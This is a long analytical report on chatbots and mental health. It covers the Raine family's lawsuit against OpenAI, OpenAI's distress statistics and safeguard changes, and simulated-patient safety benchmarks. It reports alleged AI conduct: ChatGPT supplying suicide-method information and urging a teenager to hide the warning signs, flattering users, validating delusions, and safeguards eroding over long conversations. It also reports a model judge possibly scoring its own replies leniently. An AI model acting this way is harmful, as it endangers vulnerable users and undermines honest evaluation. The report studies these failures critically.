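Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and emotional numbness, and he later talked to it about suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT claimed to know him better than his brother did, gave him information about methods and helped him plan. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the signs hidden. This may be the most serious allegation about ChatGPT as a source of emotional support, because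 he seemed to want help at that moment.

*OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), a summary from the family's side, reports that Raine had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, 1.6% of them with self-harm language. By April he had about 300 a day, 17% of them with such language. The summary describes this as a tenfold increase, but that applies only to the share. The number of chats with self-harm language rose from less than one a day to about 50.

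The lawyers connect this rise to two changes in OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. It then instructed ChatGPT to give users who discussed suicide or self-harm a space to feel heard, and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The timing fits the family's theory, but a teenager whose depression was getting worse might have written more about suicide under any guidelines. The lawyers acknowledge elsewhere in the complaint that ChatGPT's instructions still required it to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources.

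The family claims that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. In *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), the family's lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market. According to the complaint, OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week so that it could launch the model before a Google event. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that, besides damages, the family wants age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about suicide methods.

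### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 court filing, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

OpenAI also argues that Raine misused the product. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company argued in its filing that any harm resulted at least partly from "unauthorised" or "unforeseeable" use, and its terms prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

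Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be largely true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and supply something dangerous in the next. The figure of 100 referrals could help either side, since it suggests that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and that the conversations continued. The claim that such use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of the defence, at least outside a courtroom, because OpenAI had written instructions for exactly this situation.

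### Where the case stands

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. On 3 February 2026, a judge grouped their case with 11 others against the company so that one court could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The order also paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over, but it made no finding about what ChatGPT had done.

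The group has since grown to 19 lawsuits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. In October 2026, private plaintiffs filed four more that their lawyers expect to join the group, and eight state attorneys general brought separate suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes all of these October suits. More lawsuits could give courts more conversations to compare, but they don't make any one allegation more likely to be true, particularly when the same lawyers wrote several of the complaints.

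National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as applying traditional product-liability theories to a new technology. Courts still have to decide whether free-speech protections cover a chatbot's replies. They also have to decide whether the replies fall under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

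### How a sympathetic chatbot could make someone worse

The lawsuits and the research suggest four mechanisms, with evidence of very different quality.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. It can arise because developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", which is strong evidence that the problem was real. But the admission concerned an update that OpenAI released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the version Adam used was.

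The best-supported claim is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. A likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a long, intimate exchange makes another reply in the same vein more likely.

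The family's lawyers also cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o gave acceptable replies to requests for self-harm instructions in 100% of single-question tests but only 73.5% of multi-turn tests. The multi-turn tests may also have had harder questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, the perfect score on single questions was a poor guide to how the model would behave with someone who talked to it for hours. Adam was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, according to the complaint.

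*Memory* could carry a dark theme from one conversation into the next. GPT-4o saved personal details by default and used them in later replies. Nobody disputes that the feature exists, but its effect on Adam is still an allegation. The lawyers argue that memory built up a psychiatric profile of him, and also that ChatGPT did not act on the evidence of danger it had accumulated. Both claims can be true if the software used what it had stored to personalise replies but not to assess risk. Researchers could test whether memory carries dark themes forward by running the same series of troubled conversations with the feature switched on and off.

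*Belief amplification* is a feedback loop between the user and the chatbot. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues set out a version of it in *Technological folie à deux*, a 2025 paper named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. It could work like this:

1. A user mentions a suspicion, for instance that the neighbours are watching them.
2. The chatbot, which tends to agree, treats the suspicion as reasonable.
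3. The user becomes more confident and states it more strongly.
4. The stronger statement becomes part of the conversation from which the chatbot composes its next reply, so that reply is likelier to take the suspicion for granted.

A friend would probably break the loop by disagreeing, getting bored or going home. Hopelessness could grow in the same way as suspicion. The theory is plausible because each step is a known tendency of people or of chatbots, but it doesn't establish how often the full loop occurs or whether it can make a healthy person ill. Audits with simulated patients can measure the chatbot's part in the loop.

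Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who needed hospital care after losing touch with reality in connection with AI. He regarded the chatbot as a trigger rather than the sole cause, and said that most had other stressors, such as lack of sleep or a mood disorder. It is often unclear which came first in such cases, because someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and may therefore turn to a chatbot, which is available all night.

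### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of distress and how much an update to its default model, GPT-5, had improved the replies they got. The figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
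| Share of messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in hard automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The 0.15% for suicide covers people whose conversations include explicit indicators of planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and more than 900 million the following February. With 800 million as a rough figure for October, the number of people is

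$$0.0015 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}200{,}000$$

The same calculation gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These numbers measure need and don't show that ChatGPT harmed 1.2 million people, because many of them would have been thinking about suicide before they opened it. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are at risk. Measuring harm would require knowing what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

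The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its detection methods must tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. If they wrongly flagged only 0.05% of all users, that would be 400,000 people, a third of the estimate. The methods also miss people who hint at their plans or don't mention them.

The family's summary also cites a smaller number, an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide before ending their lives. Altman took roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, as about a tenth of the world did. This assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so the estimate, like the larger number, can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk.

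### What OpenAI has changed

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The controls arrived later that month, and parents can now receive safety notifications about a teenager's use. OpenAI released the updated GPT-5 on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In February 2026, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if the user might need support. Several US states have also passed laws on chatbots and mental health.

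The measured improvement from the October update is substantial, but OpenAI defined what counted as a good reply, trained the model to give such replies and then scored the results. It also didn't publish how often replies were unsatisfactory in real use before the update, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The clinicians' ratings are a better check and show smaller gains, although they compare the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the earlier GPT-5. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard is somewhat uncertain.

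OpenAI also tested long conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. This result is the most relevant to the weakness OpenAI had admitted in August. One failure in 20 would still be serious for someone who has such conversations every night.

In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", intended to help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. The summaries use the chatbot's record of earlier conversations to protect the user, which is roughly what the Raines say its memory should have done. In OpenAI's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with the summaries and without them, so the summaries do little to worsen ordinary use. Like the other results, this one concerns the replies, and OpenAI has not shown that fewer users come to harm.

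### Loneliness and dependence

Emotional dependence is harder to detect than a crisis because it can develop without any single message looking alarming. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied it in a trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, which Cathy Fang and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

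Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Voice versions appeared to do better than text on both measures, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. These comparisons are fairly trustworthy because people were assigned to groups at random. They don't support a simple rule that intimate conversation or a human-sounding voice creates dependence.

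People usually quote the finding that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so the explanation may be that lonely people use a chatbot more. The link between use and success with the diabetes app Sweetch has the same weakness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made the average person more or less lonely.

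### The case for letting people talk to it

Many people say chatbots help them. In McBain's survey, 93% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental-health advice found the advice somewhat or very helpful. In 2024, Steven Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used generative chatbots for their mental health, and most described benefits such as comfort after a loss or better relationships. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts or had eased those thoughts.

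These reports of benefit deserve about as much weight as reports of harm. Satisfied users can be wrong about what helped them, and surveys miss people who died or stopped using the chatbot. Better evidence comes from the ChatMind trial, in which depression eased more with ordinary ChatGPT than with no treatment. But with about 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a harm that affects one user in a hundred.

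Without a chatbot, many users would realistically have nobody to talk to, because therapy is expensive and waiting lists are long. Some people also tell a chatbot things they are too ashamed to tell a person. If ChatGPT ended every conversation that mentioned suicide, it would turn these people away just after they had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

The best defence of OpenAI's 2024 decision to have ChatGPT listen to users in despair, rather than refuse to answer, is that repeated refusals might leave them feeling more alone. The family's lawyers treat refusal as the safer policy, but in a 2014 review of 13 studies, Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts when researchers asked people about them, and crisis counsellors generally let people talk. This argument doesn't excuse what the family says happened later. A chatbot can listen and still refuse to discuss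 suicide methods, and no crisis counsellor would advise a teenager to hide the danger from his parents.

The last argument is about causation. Connecting a death to a chatbot's design requires establishing what the chatbot wrote, whether a design choice led to it, and whether the person would otherwise have lived. Transcripts can settle the first, and internal documents and experiments can help with the second. The third is very difficult to establish in any single case, because suicide usually has several causes and nobody can observe the same person's life without the chatbot. Under California law, the family will have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death, but not that it was the only cause. A verdict either way would apply that standard to one person's circumstances, so it would provide little evidence about the risk to other users.

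OpenAI can estimate that risk better than any court. It could give each new safeguard to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest, then compare how many in each half return with signs of suicidal planning. With about 1.2 million people showing such signs every week, even a modest difference would be detectable. Detection software would miss people who stopped writing, so researchers would also need to contact some users who had agreed to this in advance and ask how they were.

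## Safety tests with simulated patients

OpenAI could measure how its safeguards affect real users, but outside researchers rarely see real conversations, and it would be unethical to send suicidal people to a chatbot to find out whether it harms them. Researchers therefore often use simulated patients, which are language models instructed to play a person with a given problem. Four tests published in 2026 broadly agree on which chatbots are safer, but give very different impressions of whether the best ones are safe, because they use different patients and count different things as failures.

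### How a test works

The tests follow roughly the same steps:

1. Researchers write a patient profile, which covers the person's problem, manner of speaking and reason for using the chatbot. One profile describes someone who suspects that they are being watched and wants the chatbot to agree.
2. A language model plays the patient. Its instructions tell it to stay in character and never mention the test.
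3. The chatbot replies, the simulated patient responds to that reply, and the exchange continues for a set number of turns (a turn is one message and one reply). Software records the conversation.
4. An LLM judge scores the conversation against written criteria.
5. Clinicians rate a sample of the conversations without seeing the judge's scores, and the researchers calculate how closely the two agree.

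Unlike the fixed questions in Google's SHARP framework, a simulated patient can react to what the chatbot writes, so the test can detect a chatbot that starts well but gets worse during a conversation. The test is also cheap enough to repeat for every new model. However, language models play both the patient and the judge, and an error by either can look like a fault in the chatbot.

### SIM-VAIL's 30 patients

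*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called SIM-VAIL. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in August as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026).

Each simulated patient has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also has one of six intents. The patient may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, offer reassurance, take the place of other people, play down symptoms or glorify them. All 30 combinations talked to nine chatbots, three times each:

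$$5 \times 6 \times 9 \times 3 = 810 \text{ conversations}$$

The conversations lasted up to ten turns. The judge scored every turn, and every conversation as a whole, on 13 dimensions of risk. These include encouraging self-harm, reinforcing false beliefs, fostering dependence and giving unsafe medical advice. With 6,367 turns in the preprint's data, the number of scores is

$$13 \times (6{,}367 + 810) = 93{,}301$$

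This is probably the source of the study's figure of more than 90,000 ratings. A language model produced these ratings, although the University of Oxford calls them "clinical ratings" in its announcement.

One of the 13 dimensions is an overall score for concerning behaviour, from 1 to 10. The average varied with the patient's vulnerability, the patient's intent and the chatbot:

| | Highest risk | Intermediate | Lowest risk |
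|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Psychosis, mania | Depression, insecure attachment | OCD |
| Intent | Glorification, dependence | Confirming beliefs, risky action, playing down symptoms | Reassurance |
| Chatbot | Grok 4 | The other seven | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Some combinations of chatbot, condition and patient behaviour departed from these averages. Patients with OCD generally got safer replies, but not when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or sought help with a risky action. Grok 3 and Grok 4 did especially badly with mania, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with patients who sought dependence or glorification. A developer who tested a chatbot only with simulated depressed patients could therefore miss a serious fault.

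Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed much better than the other chatbots. A follow-up analysis counted conversations that continued after a reply scored at least 7 before the ninth turn. This happened in 2 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations and 516 (72%) of the other chatbots' 720.

However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the patients and scored the individual turns. A peer reviewer noted that Claude seemed to rate its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. Scores from the Claude and GPT judges had a correlation of 0.9, but a correlation can be high even if one judge is consistently more lenient. Slight leniency could not explain a gap between 2% and 72%, though it could affect closer comparisons.

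The 72% also does not estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the simulated patients were instructed to steer the chatbot towards a harmful response. The University of Oxford gives the same warning. The nine models date from May 2024 to September 2025, and newer ones were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

### How risk builds over a conversation

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. They sorted the conversations into four patterns: risk stayed low throughout, rose gradually, rose soon after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell.

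The researchers, who had earlier described belief amplification, attribute much of the increase to "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which an apparently supportive reply strengthens whatever keeps the patient unwell. In an example from the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a person reports that the driver of a white van is monitoring them, and the chatbot praises their awareness and contrasts it with paranoia. With OCD, the loop can consist of repeated reassurance, which brings brief relief and makes the person more likely to ask again.

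A peer reviewer objected that rising risk does not prove there is a loop, because a chatbot might become more dangerous whatever the patient wrote. The researchers responded with an experiment. They took 516 conversations back to the first reply that scored at least 7 and reran them with one message changed:

- When they made the patient's previous message calmer, the chatbot's reply was much less concerning.
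- When they replaced the chatbot's own reply with a safer one, its next reply scored about 0.7 points lower on the ten-point scale. Five turns later, the difference was about 0.4.

This is good evidence that the chatbot responds to the patient and to its own earlier replies. But replacing one reply helped only modestly, so a single correction would probably not make a dangerous conversation safe. There is much weaker evidence that the chatbot's replies affect the patient. The simulated patient was only slightly less insistent after a safer reply, and it was still under instructions to keep insisting. A simulation can't establish whether a real person would calm down or become more convinced.

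The preprint also suggests that reducing one kind of harm could increase another, but its data give this little support. Conversations that went badly in one respect usually went badly in others. A single underlying factor accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while the next factor, which separated different kinds of harm, accounted for less than 9%.

### VERA-MH and the question chatbots don't ask

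VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, but in more detail. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared VERA-MH's automated scores with clinicians' ratings. The study used ten patient profiles, three models to play the patients and three chatbots, which gave 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

The test covers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human help, is supportive, and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. The chatbot's handling of each applicable area is rated as good, flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or potentially very harmful. One serious fault is enough for the worst rating in that area.

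Three clinicians rated each conversation. They judged that the chatbot had missed signs of risk in only 4 of 270 ratings, but that it had failed to check whether the person was suicidal or currently unsafe in 144 (53%). For instance, a chatbot might offer sympathy and a helpline number to someone who feels like a burden without asking whether they are thinking of killing themselves. It would then not know whether the person needed emergency help or someone to talk to that week.

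The test covered GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer chatbots may ask more often. The 53% also depends on the ten patient profiles, which cannot represent everyone who thinks about suicide. None of the simulated patients was under 18, although many teenagers use chatbots for support.

### K-Bench's high scores

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), released in September, is much broader. It tested 125 configurations of 33 models. A configuration is a model with a particular set of instructions and a setting for how much it reasons before replying. Each configuration had a conversation of up to 20 turns with each of the same 200 simulated patients, for a total of 25,000 conversations.

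The profiles draw on accounts from people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. Of the 200 patients, 160 had at least one of these risks and 40 had none. The risks could emerge gradually or occur together.

The results look reassuring. Seven configurations of four models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 96.1, and a small IBM model had the worst, 52.4.

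The combined-risk score is roughly the average of two parts, and one of them is very easy. The average configuration scored 99.8 for clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk, but only 79.9 for exploring it. A combined score of 95 therefore usually means about 90 for exploration:

$$\frac{100 + 90}{2} = 95$$

In both VERA-MH and K-Bench, chatbots usually recognise that something is wrong, but some don't ask enough about it. This weakness looks much larger in one test than in the other.

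Telling chatbots to be a warm source of emotional support did not reliably help. It raised the risk score in 24 of 61 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37. The small IBM model's score rose by 18 points, but changes among the leading models were smaller and mixed. More reasoning lowered the score more often than it raised it. A developer who changes the instructions or the amount of reasoning should therefore test the chatbot again.

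### How 94% agreement can hide missed cases

The K-Bench judge gave exactly the same answer as the clinicians' consensus in 94.2% of 6,751 comparisons. However, when danger is rare, raw agreement is a poor guide to whether the judge can be trusted.

Suppose clinicians review 1,000 replies and consider 50 of them dangerous. In this invented example, the judge also agrees with them 94.2% of the time:

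| | Judge: dangerous | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: dangerous | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Clinicians: safe | 18 | 932 | 950 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 10 dangerous replies and 932 safe ones. Yet the judge has missed 40 of the 50 dangerous replies. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly dangerous cases that a test catches:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{10}{10 + 40} = 20\%$$

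A judge that called every reply safe would have a sensitivity of zero and would still agree with the clinicians 95% of the time.

*Chance-corrected agreement* allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each side kept its overall share of "dangerous" ratings but gave them out at random. Here, that expected agreement is

$$0.05 \times 0.028 + 0.95 \times 0.972 \approx 0.925$$

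and the corrected figure is

$$\frac{0.942 - 0.925}{1 - 0.925} \approx 0.23$$

Perfect agreement would be 1, so 0.23 is poor.

None of this shows that K-Bench's judge is poor. Its 94.2% agreement with the clinicians' consensus combines many kinds of question. Vowels and colleagues report that the judge matched the consensus on every clinical-judgement item, but on only 87% of items about exploring risk and 77.5% of ratings of how severe the suicide risk was. Agreement was therefore highest where the chatbots themselves had least trouble. The 94.2% also covers all 151 transcripts that clinicians rated, apparently including some that the team used to refine the judge's instructions. It would be more informative to know how often the judge catches dangerous replies in new transcripts.

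Vowels and colleagues point out that the judge agreed with the consensus more often than individual clinicians agreed with each other (89.4%). The comparison is not quite fair, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes and is therefore easier to match.

Bentley and colleagues report that chance-corrected agreement among VERA-MH's clinicians was 0.77, and 0.76 with a GPT-4o judge included as another rater. The judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other.

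Even so, the four models tested as judges missed serious failures. Of the 106 cases that the clinicians' consensus identified as having high potential for harm, the models caught between 82 and 90, a sensitivity of 77% to 85%, despite chance-corrected agreement of about 0.8 with the consensus. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several judges, which could catch more failures but would probably raise more false alarms if one judge's warning were enough to flag a reply.

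SIM-VAIL has the weakest support from clinicians, despite the words "clinically validated" in its title. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges, and their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, which means the judge's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the doctors' scores. However, the doctors agreed even less with each other (0.41). They rated each exchange without seeing the rest of the conversation, and most of those who gave a specialty were family or general doctors. The University of Oxford describes the agreement between the judge and the doctors as "substantial", which overstates it. The judge did much better at the easier task of separating conversations chosen to be clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

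### Testing companion apps

SIM-VAIL, VERA-MH and K-Bench don't test chatbots quite as the public uses them. SIM-VAIL and K-Bench access the models through an interface meant for developers. An app may add memory, content filters, a local helpline or its own personality, any of which could make the chatbot safer or more dangerous.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested public products instead. Their study, released in October, covered four general-purpose chatbots, Replika, and three characters on Character.AI, a service that lets users create and talk to fictional personalities. Six simulated people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, talked to each chatbot both as someone having suicidal thoughts and as someone planning suicide. The researchers repeated each combination ten times, producing 960 conversations of 20 turns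 each.

The judge raised a red flag for each harmful behaviour, such as discouraging human contact, replacing professional care or helping with a plan. The share of conversations with at least five red flags was:

| Chatbot | Five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
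| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character presented as a therapist did worst. Companion apps were fairly good at listening without judgement, but rarely referred people to crisis help. They also became more harmful when the simulated patient moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan. Replika's average number of red flags rose from 6 to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but did not always respond safely.

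The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Six experts, not all of them clinicians, reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check the judge's ratings of the conversations, so the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are unknown. The study also can't show that the apps' design caused the harm, because it did not test the same underlying models without the apps. Still, the difference between the companion apps and the best general chatbots is large enough to take seriously.

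### Why the tests disagree

Three of these models also appear in K-Bench, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| | K-Bench combined-risk score | Five or more red flags in the companion-app test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5 | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.9 | 82.5% |

(The K-Bench scores are for the default instructions and reasoning settings. Grok scored about 88 with reasoning switched off.)

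Both tests rank the chatbots in the same order, but GPT-5.5 looks nearly perfect in K-Bench, while in the other test it received at least one red flag in 48% of conversations. This is partly because K-Bench averages many items, most of which a good chatbot gets right, whereas one bad reply is enough for a red flag. A chatbot that gave a bad reply at random one time in 30 would have a flag in about half of its 20-turn conversations, even though 97% of its replies were acceptable.

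The tests also cover different faults. Chatbots score higher on K-Bench if they ask about suicide, self-harm, violence and drugs, but K-Bench is not designed to test whether they encourage delusions or manic plans. A model could therefore do well on K-Bench and badly on SIM-VAIL without either test being wrong. SIM-VAIL's simulated patients try to draw out a harmful reply, while K-Bench's reveal their problems gradually. Those in the companion-app test come from a multilingual Singaporean setting, and a model trained mainly on American or British English may misread them.

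These scores are good evidence that some chatbots are safer than others under the same conditions. They can't show that a chatbot is safe enough for the public, because that also depends on how many users resemble the simulated patients and how much harm each failure causes. If a million people in crisis used a chatbot, a failure in 1% of their conversations could affect thousands.

### Scripted patients and short conversations

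Simulated patients may not behave like real ones. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated the patients' messages 4.1 out of 5 for realism, but VERA-MH's clinicians rated the patients' way of communicating only 2.9 and called the patients repetitive. The SIM-VAIL ratings may be higher because the doctors saw single messages, and repetition is only noticeable over a whole conversation. VERA-MH's patients also disclosed their suicidal thoughts as openly or guardedly as intended in only 37% of ratings. This is a serious problem for a test of whether chatbots can spot subtle signs.

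Vowels and colleagues compared the language of K-Bench's simulated patients with that of real users in 50 conversations with a chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But the Amanda studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison used only simulated patients without a risk and provides no direct evidence that the suicidal ones were realistic. Researchers could get such evidence by asking people who have been suicidal to review the simulated conversations, or by comparing these with real conversations that users agreed to share.

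The conversations are also short. SIM-VAIL's stopped after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the patient marked the test as complete. When the researchers extended the shorter conversations to ten turns, the average risk score rose by only 0.23 points, but this does not show how risk changes after ten turns. Adam Raine, according to his family, was having hundreds of chats a day with ChatGPT.

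Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that researchers should score the whole course of a conversation instead of its end point. A test that scored only the last reply would give the same mark to a conversation in which risk climbs slowly from 1 to 5 and one in which it peaks at 9 before falling to 5. The first might need an earlier warning, while the second shows that the chatbot can recover but let the risk rise too high. Morrin also cites an OpenAI test of up to 40 turns in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got worse as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed steadier, an improvement that a short test could have missed.

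SIM-VAIL already meets part of Morrin's proposal by scoring each turn. The harder part is to measure people as well as text. After a conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue chatting. They could then follow up on participants' sleep and behaviour. Morrin also calls for clinicians to report suspected cases and for consenting patients to donate transcripts that researchers can link to health records.

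This would be slower and raise difficult privacy questions, but it would address a problem that better simulations can't solve. Two people can write the same words in very different states of mind, and a reply that satisfies a judge may not help either of them. For example, a test might reward a chatbot for ending a conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide. Morrin compares this to a therapist walking out of the room, and cites research linking abrupt endings in therapy with poorer outcomes. That evidence is indirect because it comes from human therapists, but it is a good reason to test such rules before assuming they are safe.

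### Who builds the tests

Several of the people who design these tests work for companies with an interest in the field. Spring Health, a mental-health company, built and funded VERA-MH. It employed all six clinicians who rated the conversations, and everyone who wrote the validation study owns shares in Spring Health's parent company. The UK's ESRC Digital Good Network and the company Kivira Health funded K-Bench, and Kivira's chief technology officer co-led the project. SIM-VAIL came from Oxford, University College London and the UK AI Security Institute, but Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* also lists Microsoft AI among the institutions involved. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not one of the nine tested.

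These interests could lead a company to favour criteria that its own product meets, even unintentionally. They don't make the results wrong, though, and companies have useful expertise and money for this work. Staff at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, built the companion-app test with the research organisation FAR.AI, so its origin is more independent. But its judge has been checked less against clinicians than the other tests' judges.

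Spring Health has published VERA-MH's code, conversations and clinician ratings, so anyone can check them for mistakes or bias. But developers can also train their chatbots on the published cases, which could raise their scores without making the chatbots safer for real people. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's simulated patients, transcripts and judge instructions private to prevent this, but outsiders then cannot check the scoring. A reasonable compromise would be to let independent auditors see the private material and rate a fresh sample with enough dangerous replies to measure how many the judge misses.

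## Wellness product or medical device: the FDA's unfinished rules

Researchers can use simulated patients to show that one chatbot is safer than another, but they can't keep an unsafe chatbot off the market. In the United States, that power belongs mainly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and depends on whether the chatbot is a medical device. Most coaches people use are wellness products or general-purpose chatbots, and their makers don't have to prove to the FDA that these products work. As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

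### How a claim turns software into a device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The best evidence of that intent is usually the maker's labels and advertising. In 2016, Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

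Under its guidance *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, revised in January 2026, the FDA does not enforce its device requirements against a low-risk product whose maker promotes it only for general wellness. The maker can mention fitness, sleep or stress, but can mention a chronic disease only to make a widely accepted point about healthy habits, such as that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The 2026 revision mainly gave more freedom to wearables. For instance, a wristband can now estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the maker offers the figure purely for wellness and the product doesn't guide treatment.

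Three invented claims show where the boundaries lie:

| Claim | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
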